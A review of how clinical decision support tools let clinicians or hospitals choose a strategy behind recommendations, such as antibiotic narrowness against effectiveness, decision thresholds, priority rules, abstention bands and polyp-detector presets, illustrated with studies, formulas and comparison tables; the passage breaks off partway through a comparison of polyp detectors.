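# Letting clinicians choose the strategy behind an AI recommendation: safety-first, coverage-first and similar settings

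## What does it mean to choose the strategy behind a recommendation?

A clinical decision support tool is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. Developers fix the aim of many such tools in advance. Other tools have a control that lets someone change the aim, for example to miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, or to favor a narrower drug that is more likely to fail. Any such control is a strategy setting, whoever operates it. A preset is a strategy setting offered as one of a few named options, such as "high sensitivity". A slider is a strategy setting that moves continuously between two extremes.

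When a doctor suspects that a patient has a serious bacterial infection, treatment often has to begin 24 to 72 hours before the laboratory can report which bacterium is responsible and which drugs act on it (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026, *ARMD-Predict*). For this early, or empiric, treatment, a broad-spectrum antibiotic will probably work because it acts on many kinds of bacteria. A narrow-spectrum antibiotic acts on fewer, but it may work just as well in that patient, and it does less to promote resistance. A tool could recommend the drug most likely to work, or the narrowest drug that is likely enough to work.

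MacFadden, Coburn and colleagues (2020), in *Using Genetic Distance from Archived Samples for the Prediction of Antibiotic Resistance*, compared two rules for choosing an antibiotic. They sequenced *E. coli* from 968 episodes of infection in Ontario, predicted from each sample's genetic relatives which of five antibiotics would work, and applied both rules to those predictions. Under the rule that favoured narrow drugs, 89 to 98% of the recommended drugs would have worked, and 47 to 70% of the recommendations were for narrower drugs that a patient can take by mouth. Under the rule that put effectiveness first, 98 to 100% would have worked, but only 0 to 5% were narrower oral drugs. The study was retrospective and the species of bacterium was already known, which made the problem easier than it is at the bedside, and no clinician chose between the rules. Still, it shows that changing the rule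 can greatly change the recommendations even when the evidence about the patient is the same.

### Estimate, objective and recommendation

A tool bases its recommendation on an estimate of how likely each outcome is and an objective that defines which outcomes matter and how much. A strategy setting changes the objective but not the estimate.

Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, built a tool that recommends antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Their models estimate the probability that each antibiotic will work for a given patient. A separate number sets how much effectiveness matters relative to avoiding broad-spectrum drugs, and the tool recommends the drug with the best combined score. Changing that number can change the recommendation for a patient even when the probabilities stay the same.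 The researchers compute a set of policies, each the best available for some weighting of the two goals, and let users pick one instead of asking doctors to name the number. These policies trace what engineers call a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another.

The separation matters because a doctor who rejects a narrow drug may disagree with the tool in either of two ways, and laboratory results can settle only the first. The doctor may think the tool has the probability wrong, or may accept the probability but think a one-in-ten chance of failure is too high for this particular patient.

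Some controls on a tool change the estimate or the display without changing the strategy behind the recommendation. Müller, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *A Risk-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Patient-Specific Antimicrobial Therapy (iBiogram)*, describe a prototype in which the clinician changes the estimate by selecting the patient's syndrome, other illnesses and previous antibiotics. The clinician can also switch the display between a regimen's "predicted coverage" and its "remaining risk". The researchers define remaining risk as the probability that the infecting organism resists the treatment, so the two displays seem to express the same quantity in opposite terms.

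Some designs also do not separate the three parts. Boominathan and colleagues tested another method that trains a separate model for each version of the trade-off, and each model recommends a drug directly from the patient's record. Users can still choose among the versions, but the models produce no probability of success for them to inspect. The parts are even harder to separate in a language model, because a written instruction to be cautious could change the probabilities it outputs as well as its advice.

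### The words for errors

Choosing an objective often means choosing which errors to avoid, and a few standard measures describe those errors. For example, in *Local audit of empiric antibiotic therapy in bacteremia*, Bai, Irfan and colleagues (2021) asked whether a long-term intravenous line in the arm could be a warning sign that a bloodstream infection was caused by *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that requires particular antibiotics. A patient with the line and *Pseudomonas* is a true positive, and one with the line and some other bacterium is a false positive. A patient without the line who has *Pseudomonas* is a false negative, and one with neither is a true negative.

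Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition.

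Appropriate reliance means that a user accepts the tool's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Strategy settings make this harder to judge. For example, a narrow antibiotic can be the right recommendation for a tool that aims to limit the use of broad-spectrum drugs, but the wrong one for a doctor who wants the highest chance of cure. If that doctor overrides the recommendation, it isn't a sign of misplaced distrust.

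### The controls that count

Six kinds of control can change a tool's objective:

- A threshold, or operating point, is the score above which the tool raises an alert or recommends action. In the *INSPIRE Trial* of antibiotic choice for skin infections, which ran in 92 hospitals, a prompt appeared when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug. It recommended a standard one if the patient's estimated risk of a multidrug-resistant infection was below 10%. The threshold guards against needless broad treatment and accepts that a few patients will start on a drug that does not work.
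- Weights say how much one outcome counts against another. Stothers, Stothers and colleagues (2025), in *Radiation-Preserving Selective Imaging for Pediatric Hip Dysplasia*, studied when an infant who has had a hip ultrasound also needs an X-ray. They put a cost on each X-ray and a penalty on each abnormal hip that goes without one. A heavier cost on X-rays guards against radiation and accepts more missed hips.
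- An order of priorities makes the tool satisfy one goal before it considers the next. Banjar (2026), in *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response*, simulated insulin pumps in people with type 1 diabetes who fast during Ramadan. One rule discarded every dosing policy that allowed too much low blood sugar, and only then looked for the most time in the healthy range. With weights, a large gain on the second goal can buy a small loss on the first. Here it cannot.
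- A limit on a tolerated harm caps one outcome and lets the tool do its best on the others. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *ALMo*, built a planner for internal radiotherapy of cervical cancer. Clinicians set an ideal "aim" and a strict "limit" for each organ; for the bladder, guideline values are 513 and 601 centigray. A tighter limit protects the bladder and may leave part of the tumour with too little radiation. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* applies the same idea to a hospital's use of broad-spectrum drugs.
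- Willingness to abstain governs how readily the tool declines to decide a case and passes it to a person or a further test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, let clinicians state the lowest positive and negative predictive values they will accept from a mammography program. Scores that meet neither target go to a radiologist. Stricter targets guard against automated mistakes and accept more work for people. Under one policy that tolerated no missed cancer, the program could no longer clear any case on its own.
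- A written instruction can do the job of a setting in a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reproduces the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each case, of a tool for clinics in Nairobi. It tells the model to grade a treatment plan "Red" for a serious mismatch between treatment and diagnosis. A looser definition of "Red" would catch more errors and interrupt clinicians more often.

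These controls overlap. Kim and colleagues can derive the cutoffs for their mammography program either from reliability targets or from weights on each kind of error and correct decision. Both methods may lead to the same recommendation, but with targets the person in charge decides how reliable a clearance must be, while with weights they decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer.

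### Who sets it, and how often

Developers and hospitals, as well as the clinician using the tool, may choose the strategy. Developers choose it when they ship a program with a preset threshold, as the vendors of the two mammography programs in Kim and colleagues' comparison did. Hospitals can set it through policy. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the tool withholds a recommendation if the drug breaks an antibiotic stewardship rule, even when the clinical rules would allow the drug.

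Clinicians using the radiotherapy planner adjust aims and limits for a patient while that patient is under anaesthesia. Patients can also influence the strategy. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), an experiment on clinical language models, the system prompt instructs the model to include any stated patient preferences in its reasoning, so the developer's standing instruction and the patient's own words can both affect a single recommendation.

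A standing setting, like the 10% threshold in the skin-infection trial, applies to every patient until someone changes it. A clinician can change a case-by-case setting for each patient. Some designs fall in between because the target varies between patients, but the clinician does not choose it each time. For example, Müller and colleagues vary the acceptable risk of an ineffective drug with the severity of the illness. Their target for severe sepsis is a risk below 10%, and they accept a higher risk for a urinary infection.

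### The senses of "coverage"

"Coverage" has at least five technical senses in the literature on these tools, and a coverage-first tool would behave differently under each.

| What "coverage" measures | Example | Putting it first means | Harm it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug acts on this patient's infection | The *E. coli* in the patient's blood is susceptible to the drug | Choosing the drug most likely to work | More use of broad drugs |
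| The range of bacteria a drug acts on | A regimen that includes activity against *Pseudomonas* | Broadening or adding drugs | Side effects and resistance |
| The share of cases the tool decides itself | The tool diagnoses 80 patients in 100 and passes on 20 | Abstaining less | More wrong automatic decisions |
| The share of a tumour that receives enough radiation | 95% of the target volume instead of 90% | Raising the dose | More radiation to nearby organs |
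| How often a statistical bound holds | The true hip angle is above the tool's lower bound nine times in ten | Using wider safety margins | More X-rays |

The first two senses are the easiest to confuse, because a broader drug usually has a better chance of working. In an audit by Bai and colleagues of 201 bloodstream infections at three Canadian hospitals, 56 were treated with empiric antibiotics that did not act on everything in the blood culture. Yet in 21 of those 56, the regimen still covered *Pseudomonas*, which the cultures showed to be unnecessary. These patients had coverage in the sense of breadth but not in the sense of a match. Treatment can also be adequate but needlessly broad, as when a patient with susceptible *E. coli* receives two powerful drugs and needs only part of what they cover.

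Gárate and colleagues use "coverage" in two senses within one antibiotic framework, for the activity of a drug and for the proportion of cases in which the tool makes any recommendation. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) avoids this confusion by using "autonomous coverage" for the share of cases that a clinical language model decides itself. That figure includes both correct and wrong decisions, so a high value is not evidence of good care. The effect of withholding a recommendation depends on what happens to the case next. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* notes that abstention adds almost no burden if a radiologist would have read the scan anyway, but considerably more if it leads to a repeat scan.

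In the hip study the senses pull in opposite directions. At one of the most cautious settings, the statistical bound on the hip angle held about 90% of the time, and the tool sent every infant for an X-ray. At the most permissive setting that Stothers and colleagues list, it settled 55% of the hips by ultrasound alone. So "high coverage" describes the first setting if the word refers to the guarantee, and the second if it refers to the share of cases the tool decides. (The same paper also measures "femoral head coverage", which is simply anatomy: how much of the ball of the hip sits inside the socket.)

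### The senses of "safety"

"Safety-first" is also ambiguous. For the doctor choosing an antibiotic, it could mean the broad drug, which leaves the fewest infections untreated, or equally the narrow one, which causes this patient fewer side effects and contributes less to the resistance that later patients face.

There is evidence for both readings. *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis* compared 2,785 patients whose first antibiotics missed at least one of their pathogens with 12,398 whose first antibiotics covered them all. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 19% higher in the first group. In contrast, the review *Precision antimicrobials* describes a study of 1,995 people with pneumonia, about 40% of whom received broad-spectrum drugs, although multidrug-resistant bacteria caused only 3% of cases. Broad treatment was associated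 with higher mortality even after adjustment. Both findings are observational, and adjustment may not fully account for doctors' tendency to give broader drugs to sicker patients.

The right reading of "safety" probably depends on how severe the infection is. In the hospital data that Müller and colleagues analysed, ineffective first treatment was associated with clearly higher mortality in sepsis, but not in urinary infections or in pneumonia acquired outside hospital. *Mortality After Delay of Adequate Empiric Antimicrobial Treatment of Bloodstream Infection* likewise concludes that doctors may overestimate the danger of an ineffective first drug in low-risk patients. A preset that always treated the broad-spectrum drug as the safe choice would therefore suit septic shock much better than a bladder infection.

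On a third reading, a safe tool gives no recommendation when it is uncertain. Gárate and colleagues take this view and count abstention as correct whenever their rules call for it. But abstaining can also cause harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure while the software withheld predictions likely to mislead them. This reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It also led clinicians to leave more conditions untreated, which may be the worse error in this illness. The researchers advise against withholding predictions as a default safety mechanism.

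No published tool appears to offer clinicians a choice between settings named "safety-first" and "coverage-first". Banjar uses "safety-first" for a fixed rule that users cannot select, which puts avoiding low blood sugar ahead of everything else and allows more high blood sugar. In simulation, the rule raised attainment of the low-sugar targets from 39% to 79% compared with full basal insulin, but reduced time in the healthy range by 5.2 percentage points. The two names describe a type of setting, but they don't identify the harm that a particular tool allows.

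## How does the setting change what the tool recommends?

A tool that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease needs a rule for turning that estimate into advice, usually a threshold. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to calculate this threshold from the benefit of treating ill patients and the harm of treating well ones.

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, compared with leaving them untreated, and let H be the net harm of treating someone who is well. Treatment then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worth giving when

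p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the person setting it just has to judge how much worse a missed disease is than needless treatment.

The formula can also be used to find the ratio of benefit to harm that a threshold implies. For example, the 10% threshold in the skin-infection trial implies that an extended-spectrum drug helps a patient who needs it nine times as much as it harms one who doesn't. The trial's designers may have reached 10% in some other way, but setting any threshold builds a ratio like this into the tool.

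Pauker and Kassirer's rule accounts for the risk of a wrong diagnosis but not the risk that the treatment fails. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds the second risk. In the simplest case, a treatment that succeeds with probability s delivers an average benefit of s × B, so the threshold rises to H / (H + s × B). This means the doctor should be surer of the diagnosis before giving a less reliable drug. With the nine-to-one ratio and a drug that works two times in three, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%.

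### Comparing two thresholds

In practice, a clinician is more likely to choose between two or three presets than to work with a formula. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and offers two settings. Setting A misses fewer ill patients than Setting B but raises more false alarms.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
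| Ill patients found | 90 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 33% | 61% |

Setting A finds 20 more ill patients than setting B but raises 135 more false alarms. That is 6.75 extra false alarms for each extra patient found, so A is better only if one miss is worse than 6.75 false alarms. B is more accurate overall (92.5% against 81%), but accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and few doctors would accept that for a serious disease.

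If both settings are thresholds on one score, A flags everyone B flags plus 155 other patients, of whom 20 (12.9%) are ill. The threshold formula gives the same figure, 1 / (1 + 6.75). A doctor choosing between A and B is therefore deciding whether to act on a group in which about one patient in eight is ill. This is probably easier to judge than how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. The figure of 6.75 false alarms per extra ill patient found holds only where one patient in ten has the disease, and it rises for A as the disease becomes rarer.

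Developers can also build a preference about errors into a model by penalising one kind of mistake more heavily during training. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) reports that doing this in a program that classifies images of skin lesions cut dangerous misses from 121 to 56 and raised false alarms from 176 to 252. That is about 1.2 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, which looks like a very good trade-off. However, the paper describes the cost of a second look as "merely financial", which is a judgement about H rather than a result, and leaves out the anxiety of the patient waiting for an answer. A clinic that wanted a different balance could still move the threshold, but it could not undo the penalty without retraining the model.

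### Three rules for choosing among treatments

A doctor who has already decided to treat an infection has to choose among several drugs, and a single threshold on the chance of disease doesn't help with that. Write P(d) for the probability that drug d will work and S(d) for how broad it is, with a higher number for a broader drug. Developers commonly combine the two in one of these ways:

- **A weighted sum.** Choose the drug with the highest value of P(d) − w × S(d). The weight w is the chance of success that the user would give up to go one step narrower.
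- **A priority order with a tolerated loss.** Find the drug with the highest P(d), keep every drug whose probability is within δ of it, and choose the narrowest drug that remains.
- **A limit on the chance of harm.** Choose the narrowest drug for which 1 − P(d) ≤ ε, where ε is the highest chance of failure that the user will accept.

The rules can give the same recommendation for one patient and different recommendations for another. The table shows two invented patients, with w set at 8 percentage points, δ at 10 points and ε at 10%.

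| | Narrow drug (S = 1) | Medium drug (S = 2) | Broad drug (S = 3) | Weighted sum | Priority order | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1: chance that the drug works | 80% | 92% | 98% | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Patient 2: chance that the drug works | 60% | 79% | 88% | Broad | Medium | None |

For patient 2, the broad drug is nine points more effective than the medium one. The weighted sum subtracts eight points for moving to the broad drug, so it recommends the broad drug. The priority order allows a loss of up to ten points of effectiveness, so it recommends the medium drug. The limit excludes all three drugs, so the tool has to relax the limit or make no recommendation. A hospital that tested the tool only on patients like patient 1 would see no difference between the rules.

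**Weighted sums.** The infant hip study by Stothers and colleagues assigns a penalty of λ to each X-ray and a penalty of μ to skipping the X-ray when the hip is abnormal. If the chance of an abnormal hip is p, skipping has an expected penalty of p × μ, so the tool should skip the X-ray when p is below λ / μ. This is the threshold rule again, with different names for the harm and benefit. The researchers' plot comparing policies sets μ at zero, so missing an abnormal hip carries no penalty. The policy with the fewest X-rays must then come out best, so the plot can't guide a clinic that wants to avoid missing abnormal hips.

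**Priority orders.** Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, object to weighting outcomes because experts find it hard to state weights and can hardly predict how a given set will change the treatment. They had in mind a trial of online HIV prevention for adolescent men who have sex with men, with three outcomes in order of importance: avoiding condomless sex with casual partners, getting tested for HIV, and confidence in using condoms.

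Their method asks for a tolerance on each outcome, the largest loss that clinicians would regard as unimportant. It then goes down the list of outcomes and keeps only the strategies that come within the tolerance of the best possible result on each. If some strategies survive the whole list, the method picks the one that does best on the most important outcome. If the list reaches an outcome on which every remaining strategy would fall short, it picks the one that falls short by least. In symbols, it chooses

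the strategy π in A with the highest V_τ(π)

where A is the set of surviving strategies, V_τ is the expected result on outcome τ, and τ is either the top outcome or the first one on which a real loss is unavoidable. Duke and colleagues prove that a strategy which does noticeably better on any outcome up to that point must do noticeably worse on a more important one.

Simulated trials of 1,000 patients compared the rule with two alternatives. One set of trials, with a tolerance of 0.1 on every outcome, gave the average results below, in arbitrary units where higher is better.

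| Rule | Most important outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the most important outcome alone | 1.40 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Priority order with tolerated loss | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Weight all three equally | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.74 |

The priority order gave up 0.1 on the most important outcome, exactly its tolerance, and gained 0.25 on the second. Equal weights gave up 0.6 and gained 1.35. Duke and colleagues consider the equal weighting a poor result because it does badly on the outcome that matters most. This is right if the first outcome outranks any gain on the second, but a clinician might well think that gaining 1.35 was worth losing 0.6. Someone also has to choose the tolerances, though this is perhaps easier than choosing weights, since doctors are used to asking whether a difference is large enough to matter.

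**Limits.** A limit can apply to the average result or to the chance of a bad one, and the two can come apart. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, give an example with two visits. One strategy tosses a coin and treats the patient at both visits or at neither. The other tosses a coin at each visit. Both give one treatment on average, but the first gives more than one treatment half the time and the second only a quarter of the time. A limit on the average can't distinguish them. Kim and Jang therefore choose

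the strategy g with the highest V(g), subject to Pr(C(g) > L) ≤ ε

where V(g) is the chance of a good outcome, C(g) is the total amount of treatment, L is the limit on treatment, and ε is the tolerated chance of going over it.

In a computer simulation of sepsis with 21 candidate strategies and a limit of 12 treatments, 12 strategies stayed within the limit on average, but five of them exceeded it more than a fifth of the time. Setting the tolerance for exceeding the limit at 20% excluded those five. Survival was then 27 percentage points lower than with the best strategy that met the limit on average. The difference was 46 points at a tolerance of 2% and 2.5 points at a tolerance of 50%.

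Kim and Jang call this curve a "safety-utility frontier", where "safety" means avoiding overtreatment, even if more patients die. Deaths among simulated patients are therefore highest at the "safest" end of the slider. That definition may suit a drug with a strict lifetime dose limit, but it would mislead a doctor who took "safety" to mean survival.

The exact definition of a limit also affects what the tool recommends. Kim and Jang tried a stricter rule that required average treatment use in the worst cases to stay within the limit. With both rules set to 20% in the sepsis simulation, the strategies chosen under the original rule exceeded the limit about 10% of the time, and those chosen under the stricter rule about 2% of the time, so two sliders set to the same number could behave quite differently. Keeping within a limit also depends on how accurately the tool estimates treatment use.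 When the researchers made the tool underestimate use by 10%, its choices still kept average use within the limit, but with a 50% underestimate, a third of its choices did not.

### What changed in the antibiotic studies

The clearest clinical example of a change of rule is the *E. coli* study by MacFadden and colleagues, which applied a narrow-first rule and an adequacy-first rule to the same predictions. For every 100 patients, switching from narrow-first to adequacy-first would prevent about ten ineffective prescriptions at most, and it would cost roughly 40 to 70 patients a narrower drug that they could have taken by mouth. (The researchers' own summary has narrow oral drugs making up "over two-thirds" of the narrow-first recommendations, which fits only the top of their range of 47 to 70%.)

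The drugs on the list explain much of this. In the 177 urine samples in the main test set, the two narrower oral drugs, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and ciprofloxacin, would have worked in 71% and 68% of cases. Ertapenem, the broadest drug, would have worked in all of them. A rule that puts effectiveness first would therefore rarely choose an oral drug unless the prediction was close to certain. A doctor who gave every patient trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would have been wrong in 29% of cases. Under the narrow-first rule, the tool could use oral drugs for around half the patients or more and still be wrong in only 2 to 11% of cases overall, because its predictions identified many of the patients for whom a narrow drug was enough.

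How much narrower could prescribing become before it cost anything in effectiveness? *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* addresses this with a limit that applies to the whole hospital. The researchers trained models to estimate φ_ij, the probability that drug j would work for patient i, and then solved

maximise the sum of φ_ij over all patients, where j is the drug that patient i receives

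subject to two conditions: each patient receives one option, and the hospital uses option j exactly K_j times. The numbers K_j are the strategy setting. Without them, the program would give everyone the broadest treatment available.

The researchers first set each K_j to the number of times doctors had actually used that drug, so the program could only reshuffle the same prescriptions among the patients. In 770 infections from Stanford emergency departments, the program's reshuffle would have worked in 85.9% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the doctors' own choices and 79.2% for a random reshuffle. The difference between the program and the doctors could easily be due to chance. In urinary infections from two Boston hospitals, the figures were 90.4% for the program, 88.1% for the doctors and 87.5% for a random reshuffle, and the program's advantage over the doctors was statistically clear.

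The researchers then lowered the allowance for one broad option at a time and raised it for a narrower one, until the program did no better than the doctors had. At Stanford, they could replace 69% of the prescriptions for vancomycin plus piperacillin-tazobactam with piperacillin-tazobactam alone, and 40% of the piperacillin-tazobactam prescriptions with cefazolin, a much narrower drug. In Boston, they could replace 48% of ciprofloxacin prescriptions with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Each figure comes from a separate simulation, so a hospital could not expect to make all these changes together without worse results.

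These results suggest that a better estimate can make a narrower strategy possible, at least in theory. However, the program assigns drugs to all patients at once, whereas real patients arrive one at a time, and the researchers accept that the method isn't a bedside procedure. The objective also counts every infection equally. Under a fixed allowance, a patient's drug depends on who else is ill, and the program would take the broad drug away from a patient with septic shock if that meant one more infection was treated overall.

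Bucheeri, Elligsen and colleagues (2023), in *A sepsis treatment algorithm to improve early antibiotic de-escalation while maintaining adequacy*, dealt with severity by using two thresholds. Their algorithm, Early-IDEAS, recommends the narrowest drug that exceeds a required chance of working. For less severely ill patients the requirement is 80%. For patients who score high on a quick bedside measure of sepsis severity, or who need drugs to support their blood pressure, it is 90%. (The paper gives the dividing line as a score below 2 or above 2. Presumably a score of exactly 2 belongs with the severe group, and 16 of the 107 patients had one.)

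The researchers applied the algorithm to 107 adults with suspected sepsis at a Toronto hospital in late 2021, within a day of the first signs and before any culture results, without showing the recommendations to the doctors. The algorithm recommended a narrower treatment for 52 patients, no change for 45 and a broader treatment for 10, so requiring a minimum chance of success can lead to either narrower or broader treatment. Doctors had given piperacillin-tazobactam to 52 patients, and the algorithm would have recommended it for 17. Half of the ten recommendations for broader treatment were to switch from piperacillin-tazobactam to meropenem.

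The evidence that the narrower drugs would have worked as well is much weaker. Only 17 patients had a relevant positive blood culture. The doctors' choice and the algorithm's choice each covered the bacteria in 12 (71%). Among 25 patients with other positive cultures, each covered 20. The algorithm did no worse than the doctors, which is encouraging, but 71% is below even the lower of its two targets. With 17 patients, the shortfall could be due to chance, since the result fits a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 90%. Bucheeri and colleagues conclude that the algorithm could allow narrower treatment "without compromising adequate antibiotic coverage", but the sample is too small to support such a firm conclusion.

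The recommendation also depends on how the tool estimates the chance of success, not only on the chance required. In *A Comparison of Different Strategies for Optimizing the Selection of Empiric Antibiotic Therapy*, Wangchinda, Aitken and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing pneumonia regimens for two intensive care units in Michigan, both with a target of covering at least 85% of patients. One used each unit's overall resistance rates. The other grouped patients by whether they had carried resistant bacteria in the past year or taken antibiotics in the past three months. The researchers designed both sets of regimens using data from 2021, then applied them hypothetically to 129 patients from 2022.

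Under the unit-wide approach, every patient would have received cefepime and a second drug. This would have covered 83.7% of patients, and 69.8% would have received more than they needed. With the individual risk factors and the same 85% coverage target, 38% of patients would have received cefepime alone. Coverage would have been higher, at 89.9%, and overuse lower, at 40.3%. The unit-wide regimens had covered 88% of the bacteria in the 2021 data but fell below the target when the researchers applied them to new patients. A clinician who is unhappy with a tool's trade-off may do better to ask for a better estimate than to change the setting.

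### When the tool declines to decide

A tool can recommend a test instead of recommending for or against treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced their single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

The two thresholds follow from the same reasoning as before. With the nine-to-one ratio of benefit to harm and a harmless test that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, testing is better than withholding treatment when p is above about 2%, because the benefit to the ill patients it would find then outweighs the harm from its false alarms. Treating at once is better than testing when p is above about 47%, because even the patients who would test negative are then worth treating. The single threshold of 10% is therefore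 replaced by a band from about 2% to 47% in which testing is the best choice. A riskier or less accurate test would make the band narrower. So how often a tool should abstain depends on what happens to the case next, as well as on how much the user dislikes errors.

The Safety-Aware ROC framework of Kim and colleagues starts with how reliable the tool must be before it may decide alone, and derives the middle band from that. The user sets minimum predictive values, and the software uses past cases to find the highest and lowest ranges of scores that meet them. Cases with scores between those ranges fall in the "Gray Zone" and go to a person. When the user raises a target, the range of scores that meets it shrinks and the Gray Zone grows.

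Kim and colleagues compared two commercial mammography programs on 1,000 cases. The first had a higher area under the ROC curve (0.928 against 0.882), the usual measure of how well a program separates cancers from normal scans. It also left fewer cases in the Gray Zone when the reliability targets were moderate. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers among the cleared cases, the first program could clear only 167 cases, while the second could clear 290. A hospital therefore needs to choose the setting before it can tell which program is better for it.

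The 100% target applies only to those 1,000 cases and does not guarantee the same result in later ones. If a program clears 290 cases without a miss, the true rate of missed cancers among such cases could still be as high as about 1%. It could be higher if the software chose its cutoff from the same cases, as the framework's use of local data implies. The result also depends on how the user expresses the goal. With weights that made a missed cancer unacceptable, the first program cleared no cases, although it had cleared 167 without a miss under the 100% target. The cases that reach the radiologist are the hard ones, and in this comparison the radiologists struggled with the Gray Zone cases too.

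The infant hip policy shows how a strict error limit can leave a tool with nothing to decide. The tool of Stothers and colleagues uses an ultrasound image to measure an angle of the hip socket, which should be at least 60 degrees, and the share of the ball inside the socket, which should be at least 50%. Its measurements are rough, with an average error of almost 10 degrees for the angle, so the tool subtracts a safety margin from each measurement before comparing it with the normal value. The stricter the error limit, the larger the margin.

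With an error limit of 10%, the margin for the angle is 10.75 degrees, so the tool has to measure at least 70.75 degrees before it accepts the angle as normal. The margin for the share of the ball is almost 29 percentage points, which raises the requirement from 50% to about 79%. The cautious version of the policy requires a hip to pass both tests. None of the 77 hips in the evaluation did, so the tool recommended an X-ray for every infant. The result was the same with an error limit of 20%. These settings guard against a missed abnormality but defeat the tool's purpose, which was to spare infants radiation.

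The permissive settings cleared 43% of hips without an X-ray at an error limit of 35%, and 55% at a limit of 40%, and the rate of missed abnormalities among the cleared hips also rose. But these settings also loosened the rule, letting a hip pass on either measurement instead of requiring both. The researchers present the rule and the error limit as separate controls for clinicians, but their main comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

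The margins are based on only 26 ultrasound images from seven children. With 26 images and an error limit of 10%, the method sets the margin at the second-largest overestimate in the set, so one or two unusual images could decide whether any child avoids an X-ray.

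## Which clinical tools already offer such settings, and how do the settings perform?

Most of the tools described so far are research prototypes. Products in clinical use also have strategy settings, but clinicians often can't change them. Some polyp detectors for colonoscopy do let clinicians change the setting.

### Polyp detectors: the clinician chooses

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A polyp detector analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

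Endo-AID, made by Olympus, has two presets called type A and type B. According to the manual, as Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues (2023), in *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, describe it, type A detects more potential polyps and type B suppresses more false detections. So type A guards against missed polyps and accepts more distracting boxes, and type B does the opposite. That description gives the direction of the trade-off but not its size. (Olympus also advertises "two different modes" for *ENDO-AID CADe*, but these only determine whether the marker appears on the main image or in a smaller one.)

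Troya and colleagues measured the trade-off by running 101 recorded colonoscopies from two German hospitals through both presets. The recordings contained 93 polyps.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a polyp's video frames in which the software marked it | 65.6% | 52.95% |
| Share of all frames with a false alarm | 2.52% | 0.63% |
| Average time before the first mark | 0.66 seconds | 1.32 seconds |
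| Polyps marked in at least one frame | 93 | 92 |

Type B raised a quarter as many false alarms and found 92 of 93 polyps. The one it missed was flat and in view for less than a second. The endoscopist had missed it too, and finding it would not have brought the patient's next examination forward. The newer version of a competing product, GI Genius, also found 92 of the 93 polyps in the same recordings, but its miss was much more serious. It missed a precancerous growth that stayed in view for ten seconds, which would have delayed the patient's follow-up by seven years.

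Type B looks like a good trade-off on these figures, but a polyp counts as detected even if the software marks it in only one frame, which an endoscopist could easily miss. Sensitivity also fell more for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous, than for adenomas. The share of frames marked fell from 55% to 38% for serrated lesions and from 76% to 66% for adenomas. There were only 18 serrated lesions, so this difference could be due to chance.

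A Norwegian comparison was less favourable to type B. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* (Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues, 2025) tested three products on short clips from recordings of 300 colonoscopies. Two of them let the endoscopist change the setting.

| Setting | Polyps detected | Normal frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Olympus type A | 98.7% | 5.6% |
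| Olympus type B | 92.0% | 1.7% |
| Augere "high" | 89.9% | 2.1% |
| Augere "balanced" | 84.9% | 1.2% |

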